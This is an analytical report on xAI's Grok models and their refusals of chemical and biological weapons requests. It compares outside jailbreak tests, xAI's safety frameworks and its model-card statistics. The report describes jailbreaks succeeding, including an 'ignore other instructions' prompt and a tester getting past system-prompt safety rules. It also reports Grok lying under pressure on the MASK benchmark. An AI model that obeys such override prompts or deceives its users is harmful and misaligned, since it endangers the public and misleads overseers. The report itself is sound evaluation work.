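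Both men worked for xAI's competitors, and Barak wrote that he had hesitated to comment for that reason. Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* that Marks conceded that OpenAI and Google "have issues", but argued that they at least did something to assess safety before release and documented the findings. Nolan noted that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, had recently judged that no major developer, including Anthropic, was adequately addressing those risks.

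Whatever the critics' motives, anyone could confirm their main point, that xAI had not published a report. Nolan asked xAI whether a report existed or would be published, and the company did not answer.

Marks's claim that xAI did nothing to assess safety was less well supported, since an outsider could hardly have known it. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that it was "false" that the company had run no dangerous capability evaluations. As an adviser, he was in a better position than Marks to know, but he was also defending a company he had a connection to. He gave no results, and Marks asked which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

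Hendrycks's reply also left Barak's doubt unanswered, because such evaluations would not show whether xAI had trained Grok to refuse.

Barak overstated his case when he joked that even DeepSeek's R1, which is easy to jailbreak, at least sometimes needed a jailbreak, implying that Grok 4 never did. Holistic AI's test that month found that Grok 4 handled most harmful requests safely when no jailbreak was used, though the test's examples did not mention weapons.

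In online discussions that July, some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI argued that the missing report mattered little. They said that developers' safety frameworks and test reports do little to restrain anyone and can mislead the public, and that a company's position on regulation is more important. Others replied that a developer that doesn't explain why its best model is safe probably isn't preparing for more dangerous ones. The sceptics have a point about catastrophic risk in general, but a report with refusal rates would have been directly useful for judging whether Grok helped with weapons.

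About two weeks after Grok 4's release, an xAI employee posted on X that the company "urgently" needed safety engineers and researchers. When somebody asked whether xAI did safety at all, the employee replied that it was "working on it", Field reported in *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*. xAI published the model card on 20 August. The criticism may have sped this up, but the company had already promised a revised framework for May, so it would presumably have published something eventually.

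The August documents also drew criticism. AI Lab Watch reviewed them and noted about a week later that xAI had not replied.

### Reactions from governments and regulators

When LBC asked X and xAI for comment on its January 2026 investigation into Grok's answers about weapons, it received an automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies". The British government called the findings "deeply concerning" and told LBC that it had raised them directly with xAI and expected "immediate, robust action", according to Henrys.

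xAI does not appear to have announced any change to its weapons safeguards as a result, and LBC does not appear to have repeated the test. The company may have acted quietly, as it seems to have done twice in 2025. An automated email is also not much evidence of what its safety staff thought of the findings.

Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, blamed Grok's instructions. In LBC's *Top terror expert warns 'we can't underestimate' impact of AI on terrorism*, he said that they prohibit answering if a person clearly intends to build a weapon, while Claude's prohibit giving information that could be used to create one. LBC had tried Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and none gave usable details.

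Hall's distinction is important because people can get around a rule about intent by hiding theirs, as Tech Against Terrorism's pilot later suggested. A rule about the information itself avoids this problem, but a model that follows it will probably refuse more legitimate requests.

Hall also thought that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, would eventually need the power to regulate system prompts, because the Online Safety Act of 2023 was not written with AI in mind. Ofcom could read a prompt to learn what a company had instructed its model to do, but would still have to test the model to find out whether the instructions worked.

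The government took a more confident view of the existing law in March, after Grok posted abuse about football disasters at users' request. Its technology department said the Act covers chatbots "that enable users to share content", according to Reason's *Users Made Grok Post Offensive Soccer Jokes* (2026). That phrase fits posts on X well, but it less obviously fits a private answer about ricin that the user shares with nobody.

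A company that breaks the Act can face a fine of up to 10% of its global revenue, which Reason put at more than $380 million for X. Reason's article opposed such enforcement, arguing that Grok is merely a tool and that users are responsible for what they ask it to produce. That argument is reasonable for tasteless jokes but much weaker for weapons instructions, because the harm comes from what the user learns and xAI itself accepts that Grok should refuse to give them.

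Official pressure did change Grok in another case. In January 2026, Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into sexualised images that Grok had made of real people, and the British government threatened to ban X. X then introduced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. No regulator is known to have opened a comparable investigation into Grok's answers about chemical weapons. In October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on its Grok investigation and on X's first quarterly report about suspected hate and terror content. The quarterly report covered how X handles content that users flag, not how Grok answers questions about weapons.

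US Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about his department's contract with xAI, worth up to $200 million. She objected to Grok's antisemitic posts and misinformation, and to Musk's access to government data. As Field describes it, the letter did not mention Grok's answers about weapons. In November 2026, Gliha and Freeman wrote in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, had bypassed the safeguards of Grok and three rival chatbots to obtain attack plans.

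### Quick fixes and underlying causes

Both fixes that testers noticed in 2025 followed public complaints within about a week. xAI presents this approach as part of its safety process. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published that August, xAI says that it monitors public use of Grok on X and responds rapidly to risks that appear, and that this speeds up its work on finding and reducing them. xAI repeats the point in the December edition, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025).

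Watching public use is sensible, because millions of users will find failures that a small team of testers would miss. It works better for antisemitic and other offensive posts on X, which everyone can see, than for weapons instructions, because a person who wants a nerve agent has every reason to keep the conversation private. By the time someone publicises such an answer, usually because they want xAI to fix it, Grok may have given similar answers to others.

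xAI may also fix problems without publicity more often than the public record shows, because neither the company nor a researcher who reports a problem privately has to disclose the fix.

The fixes probably blocked particular requests without addressing why Grok answered them. Ekenstam could still get round some of the new safeguards on Grok 3. Less than five months later, Grok 4 gave the July tester instructions for two nerve agents, so xAI's February changes either did not carry over to the new model or did not cover those requests. The July filters did not stop the methods the tester had already described. Six months after that, LBC found Grok's safeguards easy to bypass.

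Alice Qian Zhang, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar criticism of xAI's response to the antisemitic posts. She told Field that a company "cannot just adjust the system prompt for everything that happens" and should look for the broader problem behind each incident. Her objection applies equally to a list of forbidden words.

A crude filter is still a reasonable first step because it can block some dangerous requests within days, before xAI could retrain the model. xAI also had a reason not to describe its filters in detail, since that would help people avoid them. But it could have said when it made a change and which subjects the change covered.

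A fairly small retest would have shown how far each fix went. The tester would resend the original requests, along with reworded versions, requests about other weapons, and some harmless chemistry questions. If Grok refused only the original wording, xAI would have patched only the reported prompt. If Grok also refused the reworded requests but helped with other weapons, the fix would cover only one subject. If it refused all the dangerous requests and still answered the harmless questions, that would suggest a more general improvement. Running the same set on the next model would show whether the improvement lasted.

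## What xAI's own assessments report

xAI can retest Grok whenever it likes, and since August 2025 it has published some of its results. They look much better than most of the outside ones. In July 2025, Holistic AI got unsafe responses from Grok 4 to 15% of its overtly harmful requests and 90% of its jailbreaks. The following month, xAI reported that the same model answered about 1% or less of the harmful requests in its own test, with or without a jailbreak. Both companies could be right, because they used different requests and xAI may have tested a better protected version of the model.

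### The framework's rules on biological and chemical weapons

xAI's risk management framework sets out which requests the company restricts and how well the restrictions must work before it releases a model. The first draft, dated 10 February 2025, listed several tests of hazardous knowledge but had "X%" in place of each maximum score, with an example beside it. The example was 15% for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems on which expert virologists average 22.1%. xAI presumably expected a model with good safeguards to refuse so many of the questions that it would score badly.

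The watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out that xAI missed its own 10 May deadline for the finished version (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*).

In the August version, xAI replaced the placeholder limits with a list of restricted subjects and a maximum answer rate. The list covers five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon: planning it, getting round supply controls, obtaining or producing dangerous materials, understanding what makes certain pathogens more harmful, and doing laboratory work on pathogens. xAI drew up the list with SecureBio, the research organisations RAND and EBRC, and the US standards agency NIST. Grok may discuss these subjects in general terms, but xAI aims to stop it giving "detailed information or substantial assistance". AI filters monitor conversations for these subjects and return a short refusal when they find one.

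The list covers biology more thoroughly than chemistry, since its last two steps concern only pathogens. For chemical weapons, the main restriction on materials covers the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled list, and the ingredients for making them. Schedule 1 includes the best-known nerve agents, so the production instructions that Grok 4 reportedly gave in July would have broken the August rules.

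These rules focus on events that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so they do not cover petrol bombs or most illegal drugs. For lesser crimes, xAI relies on what it calls its basic refusal policy, under which Grok declines requests that show clear criminal intent.

xAI's criterion for releasing a model is that it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. The company measures this on an internal benchmark of restricted and harmless questions about biology and chemistry, which it developed with SecureBio. An answer rate is a better criterion than the knowledge scores in the draft, because it measures directly whether the safeguards work. However, xAI did not publish the number of queries or say whether any of them include jailbreaks.

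The number of queries matters because a model near the limit could pass by luck. Suppose the benchmark has 100 restricted queries, so a model passes if it answers four or fewer. A model that answers 8% of such queries on average would still have about a 9% chance of passing.

The restrictions have two exceptions. xAI may let trusted users, such as safety auditors and large customers under contract, get answers to restricted requests. It may also let Grok answer anyone if the information is "already readily and easily available, including by an internet search". xAI added the second exception after the draft of 10 February, which made an exception only for vetted users.

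xAI did not explain how it decides what is easily available. Comparing Grok's answers with web searches, as Tech Against Terrorism did in its pilot, would be one way to do it. Without a test of this kind, xAI could excuse almost any answer on the grounds that its parts are online somewhere. It is also unclear whether the one-in-20 benchmark includes queries that fall under the exception.

In December 2025, xAI (2025) published a version written to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. This version adopted the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The restricted steps, the filters, the one-in-20 criterion and both exceptions stayed essentially the same.

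### How xAI tested Grok 4's refusals

For the Grok 4 model card, xAI wrote harmful queries about a wide range of crimes and translated them, making thousands of queries in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. Another AI model judged whether Grok had refused. xAI then repeated the test with jailbreaks added to the user's message or, for the API, to the system prompt.

| Test | API | Consumer app |
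|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With a jailbreak in the user's message | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| With a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.01 | Not tested |

The figures are answer rates, so 0.01 means that Grok answered about 1% of the queries.

All the queries showed clear intent to commit a crime. This makes the test easier than many of the outside ones, because a model can do well by refusing only when the user states criminal intent. Grok 4 could have refused all of these queries and still answered the user who tested it in July, who said several requests were for educational purposes.

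xAI's choice of queries follows from its policy, which told Grok 4 to decline only where the intent was clear. The test therefore shows how well Grok followed the policy, but it can't show whether the policy was strict enough.

xAI did not report how often its grading model agreed with human graders. Graders in other studies have tended to flag too many safe responses, which would have raised Grok's answer rate. A rate of 0.00 leaves almost no room for such errors. Either Grok's refusals were easy to recognise, which is quite likely for openly criminal requests, or the grader was lenient and may have missed some harmful answers.

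The card also has no figures for the earlier versions of Grok whose failings xAI acknowledged, so readers cannot tell how much Grok 4 had improved. xAI's summary was oddly modest. It wrote that its safeguards could "curtail a majority of the risk", although its table shows the model refusing more than 99% of harmful requests.

The good results also depended on the system prompt, which contained xAI's refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks. In July, Grok 4 had failed nearly all of SplxAI's safety tests when run without a system prompt, so xAI was probably not adding these instructions to every API request at the time.

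xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that by September the company was placing a fixed safety prompt at the start of every conversation with that model, before any instructions from the customer. This is an improvement because a customer who forgets to write a system prompt still gets the refusal policy.

### What an answer rate of 0.00 allows

An answer rate of 0.00 sounds like a perfect score, but xAI rounded its figures to two decimal places. The true rate could be anything below 0.005. In a test of 2,000 queries, Grok could have given up to about 10 harmful answers:

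2,000 × 0.005 = 10

Probably only some of those queries concerned weapons. In the Grok 4 Fast card, where xAI used the same test, it listed 12 prohibited activities. One is creating or planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and another is making conventional weapons or explosives. The rest include child abuse, hacking, drugs and attacks on infrastructure. If xAI divided 2,000 queries equally among the 12, about 167 concerned CBRN weapons. Even if Grok had answered 10 of those (6%) and refused everything else, xAI would still have reported 0.00.

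That is an extreme case, and nothing suggests that it happened, but it shows that the rate for a single subject can be much higher than a very low overall rate.

xAI later discovered that the test had been smaller than it thought. In November 2025, xAI disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card that an error in the settings had restricted its earlier tests to the English queries. If the full set had 2,000 queries divided equally among six languages, only about 333 were in English, and about 28 of those concerned weapons of mass destruction. Even if Grok refused all 28, a 95% interval for its answer rate on such queries would run up to about 12%. The real set may have been several times larger, but xAI gave no exact number.

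The company deserves some credit for disclosing the error, which outsiders could not have found.

### What Grok 4 knew with its safeguards removed

xAI also tested Grok 4's knowledge of subjects relevant to weapons, with its safeguards off. On the Virology Capabilities Test, xAI scored the model at 0.60 through the API and 0.71 in the consumer app, about three times the experts' average. Grok also beat experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, by 0.47 to 0.38 through the API. xAI used only the questions that did not need an image, so the comparison with people is approximate.

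Grok 4 scored 0.83 through the API and 0.85 in the app on xAI's only chemistry test, which is multiple-choice. People who took the same test averaged 0.43, according to the Grok 4.1 card. Recognising the right option is easier than producing a complete and accurate method, so the scores are weak evidence of whether Grok's instructions for a nerve agent would have worked.

xAI concentrated on biology because it thought biological weapons could do the most damage. That is a reasonable priority, but it means that the company measured least where the outside reports were most serious. It did not test radiological or nuclear knowledge at all, arguing that governments restrict both the information and the materials.

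The high scores gave xAI a reason to strengthen its safeguards, and it cited the scores when it described its biological and chemical filters. They also make the refusal results more important, because a model that knew almost no chemistry would not be very dangerous even if it were willing to answer.

### Grok 4.1 and the filter test

When xAI ran the test on Grok 4.1 in all six languages, the answer rates were much higher. The model answered 7% of harmful queries with reasoning on and 5% with it off.

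Some or all of the increase may come from the other languages. If Grok 4.1 answered almost none of the English queries, and each language had the same number, its average rate in the other five languages would be

0.07 × 6/5 = 0.084

or a little over 8% with reasoning on. Many developers have more safety data in English than in other languages, so such a gap would not be surprising. But xAI did not publish a rate for each language, and Grok 4.1 may simply have been more willing to answer than Grok 4.

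With jailbreaks, the reported rates fell to 2% with reasoning on and 0% with it off. This is odd, since jailbreaks are meant to make a model answer more requests. The rates with and without jailbreaks probably count different things, because xAI described the jailbreak test as measuring whether an attack made Grok answer requests it would otherwise have refused. If so, the 2% is in addition to the 7% answered without jailbreaks, and Grok answered about 9% of the queries under attack. Alternatively, Grok may have refused more often because the jailbreak text made the requests look suspicious.

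The same card contains xAI's only published miss rates for its filter.

| Subject | Direct requests missed | Requests missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology | 3% | 20% |
| Restricted chemistry | 0% | 12% |

These are the results for the filter alone, and the model may still refuse a request that gets past it. For the combined answer rate on the biology attacks to reach one in 20, the model would have to answer a quarter of the requests that the filter missed:

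0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

For chemistry, the model would have to answer about 42% of these requests. xAI did not report how the model responded to them, so the combined rate is unknown.

xAI also did not report how many harmless requests the filter blocked, so its success with direct requests may have come partly from blocking too much. The results under attack are more informative because they show that the filter had a clear weakness and that xAI was willing to publish it.

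### Results for Grok 4.20, 4.5 and 4.6

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reported an answer rate of 0.00 on the general refusal test in all six languages. With jailbreaks, the rates were between 0.00 and 0.02. If the queries were the same as for Grok 4.1, this is a large improvement. xAI also repeated a sentence from the previous card saying that its filter refused almost all direct requests for restricted knowledge, but gave no figures.

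Grok 4.20 did less well in another test in the same card, in which an automated tool put it in detailed scenarios and tried to get it to cooperate with misuse. In ordinary chat it cooperated 14% of the time, compared with 33% for Grok 4.1. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, it cooperated 32% of the time, up from 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4. xAI thought the increase was a side effect of making the model better at following system prompts.

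xAI thus published two results for hostile system prompts, one of 0.00 and one of 0.32. The first came from a fixed set of jailbreaks and the second from scenarios designed to put pressure on the model. The scenarios covered misuse in general, so the 32% is not a rate for weapons, but it suggests that xAI's jailbreak set was fairly easy.

xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 and asked them to test its refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risks. It did not name them or publish what they found.

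xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from July, was the first to give refusal rates for weapons separately. With all its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biological queries, 96.7% of chemical ones and 97.9% of radiological and nuclear ones. xAI also broadened its general test to include requests with well-hidden intent, and its jailbreak test to include attacks over several messages. Grok answered 1.1% of the general requests and 0.73% of those with jailbreaks.

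The 0.73% figure is hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's finding that Grok 4.5 was one of the two weaker models under attack. FAR.AI's attackers may have been more persistent or more skilled. A model also tends to do better on its own developer's jailbreak set, because the developer can use the same techniques in training.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026), apparently the company's newest, reports that the refusal rates for biological and chemical queries rose to 100%. The rate for radiological and nuclear queries, which the data company Scale AI measured, stayed at 97.9%.

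The jailbreak results were mixed:

| Jailbreak test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT, a public benchmark | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Long conversations | Not given | 1.0% |

Grok 4.6 did much better on xAI's standard set and worse on the public one. xAI did not explain the difference. Training on attacks that resemble the standard set could produce this pattern, as could a change in how Grok responds to questions like those in StrongREJECT. xAI also updates the standard set continuously, so the two models may not have been tested on exactly the same attacks.

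The perfect scores on weapons are encouraging, but xAI did not say how many queries it used. The Grok 4.5 figures give a rough minimum. If xAI ran each query once, a score of 96.7% requires at least 30 queries (29 refusals), and 97.9% requires at least 47 (46 refusals). The chemistry test could therefore have had as few as 30 dangerous queries, in which case the improvement to 100% came from a single query. A perfect score on 30 queries is compatible with Grok answering up to 12% of such queries in general. With 1,000 queries, the upper limit would be about 0.4%.

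The tests also contained harmless queries, but xAI did not publish how many of those Grok refused.

The Grok 4.6 card also covers queries that are not malicious but could contribute to biological weapons work. Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the most serious ones, up from 83.3% for Grok 4.5. This rate is unsurprisingly lower than the rate for malicious queries, since requests without obvious intent are harder to refuse. In LatchBio's outside test, which hid the hazard in attached files, Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks.

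These figures may not apply everywhere people use the model. xAI wrote that it adds input and topic filters to Grok 4.6 on "some deployment surfaces", but did not say which ones. When xAI published the card, it had not yet added the model to its consumer apps or to X, where most of the 2025 reports came from.

### Why the figures are not one series

Put side by side, the cards seem to show Grok getting worse in November 2025 and then recovering.

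| Model | Harmful requests answered | Answered with jailbreaks | Separate result for biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0% | 0–1% | None |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0–1% | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 5–7% | 0–2% | Filter missed 3% and 0% of direct requests |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 0–2% | None |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.1% | 0.73% | Answered 2.1% and 3.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.93% | 0.04% | Answered 0% of both |

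The first two rows cover only English, and xAI changed the requests for the last two. Only Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 appear to have taken the same test in the same languages, so the fall from 5–7% to 0% between them is the best evidence of improvement in the general refusal rate.

The first column also doesn't show that Grok 4.1 failed the one-in-20 criterion. That criterion applies only to restricted queries about chemistry and biology, while the general test covers many crimes, and most of its queries probably have nothing to do with either subject. The filter test covers the right subjects but leaves out the model's own refusals.

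xAI does not identify any result in the six cards as its score on the one-in-20 benchmark. The closest are the results for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, which cover dangerous biological and chemical queries with the safeguards on. Both models would pass comfortably if those queries were the same as the benchmark's. There is no comparable figure for Grok 4, which xAI released before it adopted the benchmark.

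SecureBio later tested Grok 4.20 on its own set of hazardous biology prompts, and the model answered about 20% in May 2026 and 32% in July. These results do not prove that Grok missed the criterion, because xAI may be willing to let it answer some of those prompts. But whether Grok passes easily or fails badly could depend on how xAI defines a restricted query.

### Criticism and the 2026 framework

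Zachary Stein-Perlman wrote the AI Lab Watch review that called the August 2025 framework "dreadful".

One reason to doubt the framework is how xAI treated its other numerical criterion, which concerns honesty. xAI set a maximum dishonesty rate of 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Less than a month after setting this lenient limit, xAI reported a rate of 63% for Grok 4 Fast with reasoning off, or 54% with an added instruction to be truthful. xAI did not mention the limit in the model card. With reasoning on, the rate was 47%, so xAI may have applied the limit only to that mode.

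The framework did give xAI room to do this, because it recognized that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks shown by a benchmark. The same provision could apply to the criterion for biological and chemical queries, which makes one in 20 closer to a target than a firm limit.

xAI also claimed in the framework that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests" even without safety training. It offered no figures for this, and the claim fits poorly with its own finding that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the system prompt told it to.

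On 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) adopted a new framework that is less specific about weapons. Its sections on weapons risks and model release decisions no longer contain the one-in-20 criterion, the list of restricted steps, or the exception for information that is easy to find online. Removing the exception could make the rules stricter, but xAI did not explain the change.

The new version also changes the trigger for the strongest safeguards. In the 2025 versions, it was a foreseeable risk that a request would contribute to mass violence, but the new version refers to requests that "demonstrate intent" to develop or use such weapons. Its examples still include requests for help making chemical warfare agents, so the practical effect may be small. But if xAI applies the new wording literally, people could avoid the safeguards by hiding their intentions, which was Jonathan Hall's objection to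 Grok's instructions.

xAI still refers to numerical limits. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI wrote that the model's hazardous knowledge was below the framework's safety thresholds and that it would therefore give limited help to someone already trained. The framework's sections on weapons and on accepting risk contain no such figures, so readers cannot check the claim. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test with its safeguards off. Any threshold that xAI has set for that test must be higher still, at more than three times the average score of expert virologists.

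## What outside tests can establish without a developer's assessment

One genuine transcript is enough for an outsider to show that Grok gave a harmful answer, whatever xAI reports about the model. Without the company's records, it is nearly impossible to show that xAI never tested Grok for such answers. Critics made both claims in 2025, along with three others that are harder to prove than the first but easier than the second.

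| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's safeguards failed once | One authentic, dated conversation | Yes |
| They fail often | A count of answers and refusals on a fixed set of requests | Yes |
| They fail more often than rivals' safeguards do | The same requests sent to each model at about the same time | Yes |
| The answers give dangerous uplift | Accuracy checks, and a comparison of people with and without the model | Partly |
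| xAI did not test the model | Internal records or testimony | Hardly ever |

### One failure and many refusals

Outside testers can disprove the claim that a model always refuses to help with nerve agents with one confirmed answer, but they can't prove it with any number of refusals, because the next request might succeed. To confirm an answer, they need an authentic transcript that identifies the model, the date and how they accessed the model. They don't need a chemist to assess the answer, because the safeguard has failed if the model tries to give the instructions, even if it does so badly.

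The best example for Grok 4 comes from about a week after xAI published its model card on 20 August 2025. AI Lab Watch reported that the model still complied with a request for detailed production procedures for a nerve agent. The request included no jailbreak or educational excuse, so it was more clearly direct than the ones in the July test. Grok 4 refused when Stein-Perlman tried again the following week.

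xAI had not literally promised that Grok 4 would refuse everything. Its rounded answer rate of 0.00 left room for almost one harmful answer in 200. But the company had also reported that it filtered requests about chemical weapons, and an undisguised request for a nerve agent is about the easiest one a filter could face.

Refusals provide evidence more slowly. With the same kind of 95% interval as before, a tester would need 72 refusals and no answers to show that Grok's answer rate is below one in 20, xAI's criterion for restricted queries. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take nearly 3,700 refusals and no answers.

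Even 3,700 refusals would be evidence only about requests like the ones in the test, and an attacker can choose different ones. Stein-Perlman argued that if a user can easily find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on almost any request, it hardly matters how many other attacks the model resists. If one jailbreak in 1,000 always works and the rest always fail, the average success rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who uses the working one will succeed every time.

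In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that his team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had eventually broken every model it tried. The existence of a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about any one developer. The team also measures the time needed to find a working attack, which is useful for comparing models. It needed about 10 minutes to break one model with a public attack it already knew, and more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

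Davies called this a rough metric and did not name the two models. The time depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and once someone posts a working jailbreak online, other people hardly need to search.

### How often Grok fails, and whether rivals do better

To show that a safeguard fails often, testers have to count refusals as well as answers. They also need to report results by subject, which the security firms mostly did not do for Grok 4.

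A model's safeguards can be much stronger on some subjects than on others. Davies reported that his team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards on a narrow set of biological requests, but only about 10 minutes on other harmful content. He attributed the gap to developers' deliberate focus on protecting a few subjects. A model can therefore look strong in its developer's safety report and still produce toxic content for users on X.

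Grok 4 may not have had this extra protection in July 2025. The individual tester got help with nerve agents and plague bacteria, and xAI did not adopt its detailed list of restricted biological and chemical subjects until August.

Comparing Grok with rival models requires more prompts than many of the tests used. If Grok answers 15% of a set of weapons requests and a rival answers 5%, a test needs about 140 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. If the rival answers 10%, the test needs nearly 700. Sending every model the same requests can reduce these numbers somewhat, but a test with 20 or 30 weapons requests will still miss most differences of this size. SecureBio's 398 hazardous biology prompts were enough to detect a 10-point gap, but they did not cover nerve agents.

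Outsiders are in a better position than xAI to compare Grok with other companies' models, because they can apply the same requests and the same grader to each one. The results can differ widely between companies. Davies's team broke some companies' latest models in about 30 minutes, while others took around five hours.

A model's general ability is a poor substitute for testing its refusals. In a jailbreaking competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan AI, models with higher scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, resisted attacks only slightly better. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Grok 4's excellent benchmark results in July were therefore little reason to expect good safeguards.

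### Reconciling the Grok 4 results

Four assessments of Grok 4 appeared within six weeks of its release, and their results appear to conflict. The individual tester found "no meaningful safety guardrails". SplxAI gave the model a safety score of 0.42% without a system prompt. Holistic AI found that it handled 85% of overtly harmful requests safely, and xAI reported that it answered almost no such requests.

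The two security firms' headline figures conflict less than they appear to. According to CyberScoop, Dorian Granoša, SplxAI's lead red-team researcher, wrote that Grok without a system prompt was "really easy to jailbreak", so SplxAI's result mostly concerned attacks. Holistic AI's 85% comes from requests without jailbreaks, and with jailbreaks Grok 4 responded safely only 10% of the time. The remaining gap between that 10% and SplxAI's 0.42% is too large to be chance, but different attacks or system prompts could easily explain it.

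The individual tester's results are harder to reconcile with Holistic AI's. If Grok 4 had answered 15% of the tester's requests on average, the chance of seven answers in seven attempts would be less than one in 500,000. The tester could have made many more than seven attempts, but at that rate would have needed about 47 on average to get seven answers. More likely, the subjects, the educational excuses or the instruction to ignore other instructions made Grok more willing to answer. The consumer app may also have been less strict than the API.

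xAI's near-zero figure probably owes a lot to its system prompt, since even a basic prompt had transformed SplxAI's score, and to queries that all showed clear criminal intent. The company's own results were much worse on a different set of requests. As AI Lab Watch noted, xAI reported an answer rate of 14% on AgentHarm, a public benchmark of harmful tasks for models that can use tools. That is close to Holistic AI's 15%, though the tasks are so different that the match is probably a coincidence.

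It is also unclear when users got the protection that xAI had measured. According to a later update by AI Lab Watch, xAI apparently added instructions against misuse to Grok 4's system prompt in late August and published them afterwards. *AI #132 Part 2*, a September 2025 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, lists the activities that the new prompt forbids, which include creating or planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

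If xAI added the instructions after publishing the model card, that could explain why Stein-Perlman still got an answer about a nerve agent. The card would then have described better safeguards than some users had at the time. But xAI may have used different prompts in different products, or replaced an earlier refusal policy with a longer one. Outsiders cannot tell which prompt Grok 4 had in each product on 20 August.

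Wyatt Walls, who had published the changes to the prompt before xAI did, expected the new version to make jailbreaking materially harder but not to stop good jailbreakers. xAI had written that the safety instructions had the highest authority. Walls replied that they were only words until the context overrode them, and reported getting past them with the next prompt.

The choice of grader is less likely to explain xAI's low figure. If Grok 4 answered 15% of xAI's queries, the grader would have had to miss about 97% of the harmful answers to report less than 0.5%. Even a lenient AI grader should miss fewer than that. Holistic AI's human graders could have been too strict, but strictness alone would produce the 15% figure only if they misjudged about one safe response in seven.

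| Possible reason for the differences | Likely importance | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| App or API | Unclear | Yes, by using both on the same day |
| System prompt | High | Fully for the tester's prompt, partly for xAI's |
| Date and patches | High | They can find a change, but often not its cause |
| Subject | High | Yes, if testers report results by subject |
| Wording | High | Yes, by changing one thing at a time |
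| Grader | Low | Yes, if a second grader can read the responses |

Outsiders could have checked most of these in July by sending the same requests through the app and the API, with and without an excuse, and saving the responses. They cannot now, because xAI has since changed Grok 4's safeguards.

xAI's published prompts help a little, because outsiders can compare edits such as the July one that Willison noted with the dates of their tests. But they cannot see changes to the filters, and the delay in publishing the August instructions shows that the public version of a prompt can be out of date.

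The most likely explanation is that Grok 4 had some training to refuse in July, which was enough for many openly harmful requests but failed against jailbreaks and some very thinly disguised requests, and that xAI strengthened the prompt and filters over the following weeks. This fits all four results and the late August retest, but it relies on guesses about xAI's unpublished changes.

### What only xAI can supply

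If Grok refuses a request, an outsider learns very little about what it could have answered. Jailbreaks can get past the refusal but may also make the answer less accurate. Testers need a version without safeguards to measure the most that a model could contribute to a weapon, and xAI's version isn't available to the public.

AISI seems to have had a version of Grok 4 without safeguards. The first edition of the model card summarised the institute's tests in a paragraph that AI Lab Watch preserved. According to that paragraph, Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk of assisting a non-expert" in creating a chemical or biological weapon, and was similar in this respect to other leading models already in use.

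xAI removed the paragraph on 21 or 22 August without announcing the change, and left the card's date as 20 August. It kept a claim about outside testing of Grok's hacking abilities but no longer named AISI as the tester. Stein-Perlman found this somewhat suspicious and did not know what had happened. AISI could have objected to the wording, or xAI could have published the paragraph without permission. The removal does not show that the finding was wrong.

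This paragraph is the most relevant public statement about whether Grok 4 could help someone make a weapon, but it is weak evidence. "Plausible risk" is a judgement, and xAI was summarising AISI's work. The summary includes no figures or description of the method, so readers cannot tell whether AISI tested people in a laboratory, compared Grok with a web search or only graded its answers.

If the summary was accurate, Grok 4's underlying knowledge was about as dangerous as that of its rivals. Any extra risk from Grok in July would then have come from weaker safeguards, which outsiders can test.

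Without filter logs, outsiders can sometimes tell that an API filter blocked a request, as SecureBio and LatchBio did in their comparisons, but they often have to guess. After the retest, Stein-Perlman thought that xAI was filtering certain words and that the model was also refusing some requests itself, but he could not rule out a filter on the model's reasoning.

xAI's logs would show which safeguard acted and how many real requests it blocked. By reviewing a sample of the requests that got through, the company could estimate how many the filter had missed. It could publish the totals without revealing any user's conversation. An outside test cannot provide these figures, because nobody outside xAI knows what millions of users are asking.

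Testers given prerelease access to models could find failures before the public can exploit them. Davies's team has found attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's safety filters, and has helped both companies fix them. If xAI kept the July 2025 version of Grok 4 and its settings, it could rerun the disputed requests and settle much of the disagreement about that model.

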